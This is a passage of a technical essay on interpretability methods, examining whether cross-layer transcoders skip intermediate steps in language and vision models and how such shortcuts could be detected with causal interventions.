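This counts against long persistence as a full explanation, but not strongly. A feature may stay in the residual stream but change direction, and a shared dictionary would then treat it as several features. The researchers tried to correct for this by first translating each layer's activations into a common basis, but this did not clearly make features active at more layers. A feature that keeps its size while the residual stream grows can also become too faint for a sparse model to select. Finally, features were active at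 more layers in larger models, so the result may be weaker for a model the size of Qwen3-8B than for the smallest ones.

A feature's decoders are also an unreliable guide to how many layers it persists through. *fmxcoders* examined standard crosscoders, whose features both read from and write to many layers. On average, only one or two layers drove a feature's activation, even though its decoder norms were spread evenly over the layers. This finding doesn't carry over directly to CLTs, because a CLT feature reads from one layer by design, but it is still a reason not to infer from widely spread decoders that the network maintains the same feature across those layers.

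### Two profiles in one vision model

CLTs of image models show that low-cost decoders don't always lead to a strong shift. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained CLTs on two versions of CLIP's 12-layer image encoder. This network divides an image into patches, with one token for each, and adds a summary token that it uses to classify the image. Chatzoudis and colleagues measured how much of each MLP's reconstructed output comes from features that read at each layer. For a single token, the share of source layer $i$ in the output of layer $j$ is

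$$\frac{\langle c_{i \to j},\, \hat{y}_j \rangle}{\lVert \hat{y}_j \rVert^2}$$

where $c_{i \to j}$ is what the features at layer $i$ write to layer $j$, and $\hat{y}_j$ is the whole reconstruction. The shares for one target layer add up to 1, and a share is negative if a layer works against the rest.

For patch tokens, each layer's own features account for most of its output. For the summary token, the contributions come from many layers, and several early layers contribute about as much to the final output as the last layer does, or more. Both patterns come from the same CLT and training objective, so the objective alone doesn't determine how much work shifts to early layers. That must also depend on what the network does on a token, or on how well early features can predict it.

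The sparsity rule may also help keep the work local. Two of the three types of CLT in the study keep a fixed 128 features active in every layer, so a late layer can't lose its active features to an earlier one the way layers 28 to 36 of Qwen3 did, although those features can still lose their share of the writing.

Layer 0 keeps a noticeable share at every depth, even for patch tokens. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that simple visual features such as edges and textures may persist in deeper layers. That is plausible, but a layer 0 feature that reads a texture and writes what a later layer would normally compute about the object would produce the same share.

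Chatzoudis and colleagues also tested the shares by removing parts of the reconstruction of the last layer. On ImageNet-100, a classification task with 100 categories, they tested only the larger-patch version. It scored 80.5% with the full reconstruction, 74.9% without the source layer that had the largest share, and 80.6% with only the four source layers that had the largest shares, out of 12. They conclude that the shares are faithful.

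The test shows that layers with large shares supply the parts of the reconstruction that matter for classification, but not that the network itself got those parts from the same layers. If a feature at layer 2 wrote the last layer's result by a shortcut, removing its contribution would lower the accuracy just as much as if the network had a direct path from layer 2.

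## What does a skipped step hide from someone reading the circuit?

A skipped step removes a concept from the graph, so a reader may mistake a general computation for a memorised answer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al.) describes a possible case, in which PLTs and a CLT gave different explanations for the same Gemma 2 2B prediction.

The prediction comes from the MIT licence, a short permission notice attached to much open-source software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma gives the next word, "sell", a probability of nearly 100%. Lange and colleagues wanted to know whether a network reproduces memorised text with the circuits it uses for ordinary text or with separate ones.

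### Two explanations for one word

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine at the token "or". One group promotes words about selling in any form, such as "sell", "sold", "selling" and "sale". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes verbs in that tense, such as "edit", "build" and "install". Both groups promote "sell", which is why it is clearly the top prediction.

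The verb features get their input from the verbs in the list and from features for software and legal text. The selling features depend on a larger circuit that recognises the "and/or" construction and, separately, the software-licence context. They also get direct input from tokens typical of the MIT licence, and memorisation may act through these connections. Lange and colleagues conclude that Gemma's general circuits are always active, and that a few lookup features supply the difference between those circuits' prediction and the memorised word.

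The CLT graph also has a feature for words about selling, and another that is active on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. Both get most of their input from features at layers 0 and 1, which detect particular tokens or are active everywhere. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the verb features. If the CLT's selling feature promotes every form of "sell", as the PLT features do, then early features must also supply the preference for "sell" over "selling". Someone who saw only this graph would conclude that Gemma recognises the licence and recites it.

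### How good is the evidence for the verb features?

Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls. The verb features were active at the expected positions in 11 of the verb-list prompts and in none of the controls. The samples are small, so the true rate could be from about a third to three quarters on verb lists and as high as 14% on controls. But chance can't plausibly explain the difference, and a feature specific to the MIT licence should have been inactive in all 40 prompts.

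Lange and colleagues also steered two of these features, at layers 22 and 25, at a strength of −0.7×. Gemma then predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same features were active on a licence they had made up, which also lists present-tense verbs. Steering the features there moved the prediction towards participles such as "publishing" and "licensing".

The features respond to verb lists in different kinds of text, and their output can change the form of the next verb. It is less clear that Gemma's prediction of "sell" in the real licence depended on them. Suppose "sell" leads "selling" by 10 logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities, and the verb features supply 6 of them. With those features set to zero, "sell" would still lead by 4 logits, which gives it a 98% probability when only the two words are compared. If −0.7× means multiplying the activations by −0.7, steering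 removes 1.7 times the features' contribution, or 10.2 logits, and "selling" narrowly wins. The steering result is therefore consistent with Gemma having been able to recall "sell" without the verb features.

The layer 25 feature is even weaker evidence. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, numbered from 0, so no later MLP can use this feature's output. If a vector promotes present-tense verbs, subtracting it at layer 25 lowers those verbs' scores whether or not Gemma's own MLP produced such a vector. Steering at layer 22 can act through three more layers, but it also affects the output scores directly.

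Steering changed the form of the verb but kept the verb itself. This suggests that Gemma chooses the word and its form at least partly separately, since a lookup that stored only the token "sell" would have given "selling" no advantage over other participles. But both graphs have a feature for selling words, so this doesn't settle where the form comes from.

### What the reader loses

Lange and colleagues argue that a CLT could reasonably merge the verb features into a feature for the MIT licence only if they were specific to that licence. If Gemma uses them more widely, merging them removes something a researcher could have monitored or edited. With the PLTs, a researcher can record when Gemma expects a present-tense verb, or change the verb's form without changing which verb it is. The closest substitute in the CLT is an early feature that writes to up to 26 layers, and changing its activation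 changes everything it writes.

Researchers could swap "Texas" for "California" in Claude 3.5 Haiku because the CLT had an intermediate feature to edit. If the CLT had gone from Dallas to Austin in one step, they would have had no Texas feature to replace. Lange and colleagues had hoped steering would be easier with CLTs, because a CLT should represent each concept only once. They often found it harder, though they don't regard this as proof that CLTs are unfaithful.

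A researcher who already suspects that a concept matters can look for it without a transcoder, for example with a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the network's activations). But Lindsey and colleagues recommend attribution graphs for finding mechanisms that nobody has thought to look for, and nobody is likely to think of testing a concept that is missing from the graph.

The reader may also be unable to tell recall from general computation. In an example from Lange and colleagues, a language model solving a maths problem may either calculate intermediate results or recognise the problem and recall the answer. Anyone checking whether the model's written reasoning matches its internal computation needs to know which it did. If a CLT turns the calculation into a lookup by early features, the graph will look like recall in both cases.

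This affects predictions about changed inputs. Both explanations of the licence predict "sell" on the original text. If the list were changed to "publishing, distributing, sublicensing, and/or", the PLT explanation implies that the verb features should switch off while the selling features stay on, so "selling" becomes a likely next word. The CLT graph gives no reason to expect any particular form, because its comma feature belongs to the original list. The made-up licence was a similar test. Nothing in the CLT graph of the real licence would have led a reader to expect that one intervention would change verb forms in both texts.

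### How do language models recite memorised text?

Research on memorisation makes the PLT explanation more plausible, although it doesn't cover this licence in Gemma. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on data with new passages inserted. They replaced the models' internal states at the opening of a memorised passage with states from unrelated text. Only some of the later words depended on the opening, and the models produced the rest as they would in ordinary text. The models also usually memorised real passages better than the same words in random order, which is hard to explain if recitation is only a lookup.

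In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a skipped step. They trained small transformers on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" and gave 5% of the training questions wrong answers. The networks memorised these wrong answers, which they could have done without working out who Adam's mentor was. Yet erasing the mentor from the residual stream made the memorised answers substantially less likely, though the effect was smaller than on ordinary questions. A graph that led straight from the question to the memorised answer would therefore leave out a step that these networks used.

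There is also some evidence for separate machinery. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, found some circuits that can both start a recitation and keep it going, and others that can only keep it going. This finding is compatible with the PLT graph, where the direct connections from licence tokens could start the recitation while general circuits help continue it. It doesn't support a graph in which the general circuits play no part.

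### Could the PLTs have invented the verb features?

Lange and colleagues accept that Gemma may recall the licence through a shallow lookup. In that case, the CLT would be right, and the PLTs would have added a step that Gemma doesn't take. PLTs are also trained imitations, and Olah's absolute-value model shows how such an imitation can use the wrong mechanism without skipping a layer.

For each number $x_i$ in its input, Olah's network computes

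$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

so no number affects another number's output. The feature with which the transcoder memorised the repeated input $p$ (three 1s followed by 0s) writes

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

where $\lambda$ and $b$ are constants that training sets. Take $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$ as an example. On $p$ the activation is 3 − 2 = 1, and the feature writes all three outputs correctly. If the first number drops to 0.5, the network lowers only the first output. The feature's activation also drops to 0.5, but this halves all three outputs. Unless other features make up the difference, the transcoder gets the second and third outputs wrong. A graph drawn on $p$ would already show the first number as a cause of all three outputs.

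Olah says that researchers underestimated how much changed when they moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders, because a transcoder can produce the right outputs through the wrong mechanism. A PLT therefore can't serve as ground truth for judging a CLT. But Olah's transcoder memorised an input that the network handled with a general rule, and the concern about Gemma is the opposite, that the PLTs found a general rule where the network had memorised. The MIT licence is a heavily repeated text, so Olah's result gives more reason to doubt the PLTs' licence-specific connections than their verb features. It also suggests that the CLT may have memorised the licence during its own training, which could have made its graph wrong in addition to any layers it skipped.

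*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* gives a stronger reason to doubt the verb features. It compares the Jacobian of a per-layer transcoder, which describes how the output responds to small changes in the input, with that of the MLP the transcoder imitates. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Features that closely resemble single neurons reached 0.3 on their own, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. A feature that resembles no neuron may therefore have a clear meaning and still be a poor guide to how the MLP works.

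It would therefore help to know whether the verb features resemble neurons. They are in late layers, where neuron-like features made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders in the study. If the verb features closely matched neurons, it would be much harder to dismiss them as inventions. Building a graph directly from Gemma's neurons, as Arora and colleagues did for Llama, would avoid relying on either kind of transcoder.

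The study also found that in two open CLTs, features that write more to later layers tend to resemble neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. It presents this as a preliminary sign that cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a neuron writes only to its own layer, so a feature that copies one needs to write little to later layers. We would expect a negative correlation even if the later decoders did nothing worse than merge repeated features.

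### Or did the CLT just miss one feature?

A commenter on the work by Lange and colleagues found the licence example unconvincing because it may show only that the CLT missed a middle-layer feature in this one case. Lange replied that the example is meant to show the CLT missing such a feature, and that the sparsity penalty makes this a systematic problem. The team was working on more case studies to support this claim.

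But a missing feature affects the graph differently from a skipped step. If the CLT has no feature for verb lists, its reconstruction of the late MLPs should lack the preference for present-tense verbs, and the missing part will appear in the graph as error nodes. If early features write that preference into the late layers, the reconstruction can be accurate and the error nodes small. The strong connections from layers 0 and 1 suggest that early features write at least some of the preference. The CLT may also be both missing a feature and skipping a step.

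The licence example doesn't show how often this happens. Lange and colleagues began the project after noticing that results from PLTs often failed to reappear with CLTs, so the example is probably clearer than a typical case. Their contribution curves cover dozens of prompts but can't show which concepts a CLT has lost.

### Narrow features in the "greater than" circuit

A CLT can also make a computation resemble a lookup by splitting it too finely. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small predicts a number greater than 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced this behaviour to attention heads that bring the start year to the last token, and to the MLPs at layers 8 to 11, which together promote later years. They looked most closely at the 3,072 neurons of layer 10, few of which matter for the task. No single neuron can compute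 "greater than", because each one always affects the year predictions in the same pattern, and its activation only scales that effect. But the ten most important neurons together approximate the rule.

The interpretability company Goodfire studied the same task in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, using a CLT with 49,152 features per layer. Some of the features are much narrower than the neurons. Feature 349410 contributed only when the start year was 11, and it promoted numbers around 11. Feature 461858 contributed only for start years from 6 to 14. Other features promoted large numbers almost regardless of the start year. Goodfire noted that the narrowest features look more like special-case lookups than the neurons do.

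Lindsey and colleagues attribute this narrowness to the way training rewards sparsity. They describe a similar problem with addition. Evidence suggests that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs instead show lookup features for particular combinations of inputs.

Narrow features don't require cross-layer decoders. Dunefsky and colleagues studied "greater than" with a transcoder for layer 10 alone, and also found features that are active for years in certain ranges and promote the years that follow. Those ranges are wider than a single year, but part of the difference from Goodfire's features may come from how each group chose them. Dunefsky and colleagues picked the features whose activation varied most over 100 start years. By that measure, a feature active at constant strength on half of the years scores about 25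 times as high as one active on a single year. Goodfire picked features from the graph for 1711 alone, which favours features that respond to 11.

The features may also be less narrow than they look. In ordinary text, feature 349410 is active before many different numbers under 30, and Goodfire has no firm explanation for the discrepancy. It is also not certain that GPT-2 uses a general rule. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found that it uses the same circuit on prompts about prices, and even on prompts where the answer should be an earlier year, but they leave open whether the MLPs compare numbers or have memorised which years follow each start year. If GPT-2 relies on memorised years, narrow features would partly reflect how it works.

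A researcher can compensate for narrow features by combining graphs for many start years, which may reveal the general rule. But this doesn't recover a skipped step that is missing from every graph.

Feature 349410 covers only one start year, and it may also skip a step. Goodfire gives the layer of feature 425104 as 8, which implies that features are numbered consecutively from layer to layer and that feature 349410 reads at layer 7. It can therefore write to all four of the MLPs that matter most for this task. When Hanna, Liu and Variengien disrupted the layer 8 MLP's effect on the output through later MLPs, performance fell by 39%. Disrupting its direct effect lowered performance by only 14%. The later MLPs must therefore use something that layer 8 writes. If feature 349410 writes a preference for certain years directly into layers 9 to 11, it skips that step. Goodfire's measurements add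 up what a feature writes to all layers, so we can't tell from them whether this happens.

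## How can a skipped step be detected, and can it be prevented?

The usual scores can't detect a skipped step, because they rise when a shortcut reconstructs the MLP outputs well. Better tests change something inside the network and compare its response with what the graph predicts. The strongest test removes the intermediate quantity from the input to the layers that should use it and changes nothing else.

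### Why a shortcut improves the graph scores

Ameisen and colleagues scored two graphs of the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The CLT graph has a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 for the PLT graph. Across their evaluation prompts, switching from PLTs to a CLT improved the average scores more than any other change of method.

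The two graphs differ much more in replacement than in completeness, and path length can explain why. Suppose every node gets the same share $s$ of its input from sources other than error nodes. If all paths have $n$ steps, the replacement score is $s^n$. A share of 0.80 over 2.2 steps gives 0.61, and a share of 0.78 over 4 steps gives 0.37. These lengths are close to the 2.3 and 3.7 steps of the Copenhagen graphs. By this rough estimate, the CLT's slightly higher completeness alone would raise the replacement score only from 0.37 to 0.41, and shorter paths account for the rest of the rise to 0.61.

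Shorter paths can be a real improvement if the CLT has merged copies of a feature, as with Copenhagen, but skipping a step also shortens paths. Suppose the output and every late feature get 90% of their input from other features, while a feature that reads before the first MLP gets all of its input from the prompt. If the graph runs from the Dallas token to an early feature, then to "Texas", "Austin" and the output, its replacement score is 0.9³, or 0.73. If the early feature writes "Austin" directly to the output, the score is 0.90. Completeness also rises, from 0.92 to 0.95, even though the CLT's reconstruction is no more accurate.

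Zhuo and colleagues report a smaller gain with the same ambiguity. When their Qwen3 CLT could divide its active features freely among the layers, instead of having 10 in each, its replacement score on 100 prompts rose from 0.577 to 0.617 and its completeness score from 0.894 to 0.902. They attribute the gain to better reconstruction, and unexplained variance did fall, from 27.6% to 27.1%. But the change also left fewer active features in the last nine layers, which may have shortened the paths, so even if the gain is real, the CLT may still skip steps.

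The replacement score doesn't even follow accuracy closely. In the same comparison, the JumpReLU CLT left 32.2% of the variance unexplained, more than any other version, but its replacement score of 0.589 was higher than the fixed-budget CLT's. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its 452 active features, which give influence more routes through the graph.

Graphs built from the network's own neurons can't use an early feature to replace a late layer's computation, but this doesn't raise their replacement scores. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that these graphs have lower replacement scores than graphs from the Gemma Scope transcoders at 10 to 100 active units per token. Yet in the late layers of Gemma 3 4B, the most active neurons matched the MLP's response to small input changes at least as well as the transcoders did.

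Training a CLT on these scores is therefore risky. Draye and colleagues tried to optimise the replacement score directly and got unstable, noisy results. Even stable training would reward a CLT for every path it shortened. Lindsey and colleagues instead tuned GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the network's. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

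### Quiet layers and conflicting graphs

The easiest test is to look for a layer with active neurons but almost no active CLT features. If the CLT still reconstructs that layer's output, features from earlier layers must be producing it. Lange and colleagues call an uneven L0 profile the most direct signal of collapse, and consider a layer with clearly active neurons and no active features a particularly strong one.

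In a language model, this is still weak evidence of a skipped step, because the layer may only have strengthened an earlier feature. The test also misses any skipped step in a layer that has plenty of features for other purposes. It is most useful for choosing which layers to examine.

Comparing the CLT and PLT graphs of one prompt can identify the missing concept, as it did with the present-tense verbs in the MIT licence. But two transcoders of the same kind also differ, so a difference between the graphs doesn't prove that the CLT skipped a step. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* trained pairs of PLTs for one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. Features with a close match in the other PLT made up about 30% of all activations in PLTs with 32,000 features, and 14% in PLTs with a million.

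A single PLT feature missing from the CLT graph is therefore weak evidence of a skipped step. The evidence is stronger if a whole group of features with the same meaning is missing and a second PLT, trained from a different initialization, also finds that group.

The case is even stronger if the PLT features closely match neurons, because a matching neuron's activity predicts almost perfectly when the feature is active. But the comparison still doesn't show whether later layers used that step to reach the answer.

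### Removing the intermediate quantity

A researcher can test for a skipped step by removing "Texas" from the residual stream and checking whether the network still answers "Austin". A CLT graph that runs straight from Dallas to Austin implies that it will. If "Austin" becomes much less likely, the network was relying on "Texas", which the graph leaves out.

The same study ran a similar experiment on addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier work had traced addition largely to 28 neurons in the MLP at layer 18. Ablating the transcoder features that match these neurons reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Addition in Llama clearly depends on what this layer writes, but the drop doesn't show which later layers read it or how they use it.

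In the Dallas example, the "Texas" vector may directly raise the score of "Austin" because the two words are related. Removing the vector from the whole stream would then make "Austin" less likely even if no later layer had used the state to look up its capital. To test for that lookup, the researcher needs to leave "Texas" in the stream and remove it only from the inputs of the MLPs that might use it.

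### Cutting only the hand-off

Lange and colleagues consider this the cleanest causal test, but they cut the hand-off only in the Boolean network, where every quantity has its own direction. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a researcher could proceed as follows.

1. Find a direction $b$ of length 1 for "Texas" at the last token, without using the CLT. One way is to average the residual stream over questions about other Texan cities and subtract the average for cities elsewhere. The questions should have varied answers, such as the state's postal abbreviation or its largest city. If they all asked for the capital, $b$ would also contain "Austin".
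2. Find the late layers whose MLPs write "Austin" at the last token.
3. Give each of these MLPs an edited input, while the residual stream itself keeps "Texas":

$$\tilde{y}^{\,\ell} = \text{MLP}^{\ell}\left(x^{\ell} - (b \cdot x^{\ell} - m)\,b\right)$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the normal input at layer $\ell$, and $m$ is the average amount of $b$ on questions about other states. Attention patterns and normalisation factors stay as they were.

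4. Measure how much less "Austin" these MLPs write and how far its output score falls.
5. Repeat the edit with a random direction as a control, and then with "California" in place of "Texas".

| What the network does | Hiding "Texas" from the late MLPs | Replacing it with "California" |
|---|---|---|
| Late MLPs work out the capital from the state | They stop writing "Austin" | They write "Sacramento" |
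| Late MLPs work out the capital from the city | No change | No change |
| Late MLPs use both | "Austin" weakens | They write some of each capital |
| Late MLPs strengthen an "Austin" from earlier layers | No change | No change |

A shortcut feature activates on "Dallas" before the edit, so a CLT that relies on it predicts no change in any of these cases.

The test can also measure a partial error. In the earlier example, two networks could have the same graph even though one had a direct path of 0.2 and a chain of 0.8, and the other had a direct path of 0.6 and a chain of 0.4. Hiding the intermediate quantity lowers the result by 0.8 in the first network and by 0.4 in the second. The graph shows a chain of 0.4, so a drop of 0.8 would mean that the graph leaves out half of the chain.

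The most likely source of error is the direction $b$. If $b$ has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with the direction that the MLPs read, the edit leaves 64% of "Texas" in place ($1 - 0.6^2$), and a real chain may look like a direct path. If $b$ overlaps with "Dallas" or "Austin", the edit weakens those too, and a direct path may look like a chain. One check is to train a new probe on the edited inputs. The probe should no longer identify the state but should still identify the city as accurately as before.

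The intervention can also target the wrong location. In the Gemma graph, the "Texas" features are on the Dallas token, and attention carries their information to the last token, where it may have a different direction. An attention head could also turn "Texas" into "Austin" along the way. Hiding "Texas" from the MLPs at the last token would then change nothing, even though the network did use "Texas".

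A parallel direct path makes the result harder to interpret, because cutting the intermediate step then only partly suppresses "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues saw both kinds of path in Gemma 2 2B, so a researcher should expect a partial drop in that model and compare its size with what the graph predicts. The CLT may still have skipped a step if the drop is small, and the model may still have a direct path if the drop is large.

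Later layers may also compensate by writing more "Austin" when it is weak. To isolate this effect, a researcher can first give every late MLP its original input with only "Texas" removed, so that no layer reacts to changes in another. In a second run, the researcher lets the changes carry through the network. If "Austin" falls less in the second run, later layers compensated.

Finally, the cut shows that a layer depends on a quantity, but not that the layer turns it into something new. If a late MLP reads "Copenhagen" and writes more of it, hiding "Copenhagen" also reduces what the MLP writes. The researcher still has to show that the intermediate quantity and the result are different features, for instance by comparing the texts that activate them.

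### Why steering a CLT feature is not enough

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs with a different intervention, in which they changed the activation of a CLT feature and put the altered output into the network. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on features downstream. The Spearman correlation between the influence in the graph and the effect of the ablation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the pairs of features ranked in the same order on both measures.

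This is good evidence that strong connections in a graph usually correspond to real effects in the network. A feature's total influence over all paths also predicted its effect on the output better than its direct edge did, so the longer paths in the graph carry useful information. But both features in every pair came from the CLT. If the CLT has no "Texas" feature, no pair includes one, and the correlation can still be high.

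In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the local replacement model and the network in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer after the perturbation, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. They matched much less well in deeper layers, especially in size.

Skipped steps could contribute to this, because the network would react to a changed intermediate quantity and the CLT would not. But they are probably not the main cause, because PLTs, which can't write to later layers, had broadly similar cosine scores. The PLTs' squared error was lower after one layer but grew slightly faster after that. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation in the local replacement model causes much of the error in size.

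A feature that writes to many layers is also hard to perturb cleanly. Suppose layer 2 writes one unit of a signal, and layer 3 reads that unit and writes another. A CLT can represent both writes with one layer-1 feature that has two decoders. To switch the feature off, a researcher might subtract one unit at layer 2 and one at layer 3 while the network runs. But removing the first unit already stops layer 3 from writing the second, so the second subtraction takes the total to −1, a drop of 3 instead of 2.

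Ameisen and colleagues avoid this double counting with constrained patching, which fixes MLP outputs at altered values up to a chosen layer, as in the Haiku experiments. But the MLPs in that range then can't respond to the change. If the range ends at layer 5, the change reaches components that read the residual stream at layer 3, but the fixed outputs at layers 4 and 5 overwrite any knock-on effect.

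Steering can therefore make a shortcut look real. Suppose an early "Dallas" feature has a decoder that writes "Austin" at layer 10, and the range of steered layers includes layer 10. Switching the feature off then directly removes "Austin" from that layer's output. Later features that read "Austin" weaken, so the edge from Dallas looks correct regardless of what layer 10 depended on in the original network. Only the knock-on effects are a real test, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

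This also affects the correlation of 0.72. Each ablation covered the feature's own layer and the next two, so some of the agreement with nearby features was automatic. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several end layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes confirmation even more likely.

If the range ends before layer 10, the network can react, but "Austin" should weaken whether the network uses the state or only the city, because both routes start from Dallas. The result therefore doesn't show which route the network uses. Ameisen and colleagues also describe iterative patching, which recalculates the CLT's features within the range, but a CLT that skips "Texas" will skip it again during the recalculation.

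### Can training prevent shortcuts?

Besides separate decoder norms, Lange and colleagues propose three changes to training, none of which they had systematically tested.

One way to limit skipping is to let each feature write only to the next $k$ layers. A CLT with $n$ layers then needs about $nk$ decoder matrices, instead of a number that grows with $n^2$. With 80 layers and $k = 5$, that is about 400 rather than 3,240. But a feature could still skip a step within its five layers, and features that last longer would again need copies. *Chessformer* (2026) trained a CLT on only two layers of a chess network, partly to save computing power and not to test for skipping.

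Another option is to penalise uneven L0 across layers, but this could force needless features into layers that do little. Zhuo and colleagues tried an extreme version, a fixed budget of 10 features per layer. It lowered both graph scores, and they didn't test whether it reduced the number of skipped steps.

A third approach is to reward features that follow the real neurons of their layer, though such features may be as hard to interpret as the neurons themselves. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tried something similar in PLTs by initializing each encoder to a neuron's direction. After training, 92% of these encoders still resembled a neuron, compared with 11% of randomly initialized ones, and the loss was no worse. In a CLT, however, an early feature could still write a result that the network computes in a later layer.

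A penalty on the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's, which Olah tested in the absolute-value model, may suit this fault better. If a CLT has no active features at a layer, its output there doesn't respond to that layer's input, so the penalty would be large wherever the real MLP does respond. The penalty removed the memorised feature in Olah's one-layer model, but Olah did not try it on a CLT. A transcoder can also lower the penalty artificially through barely active features with large weights, and a perfect match would copy interference between concepts that share neurons.
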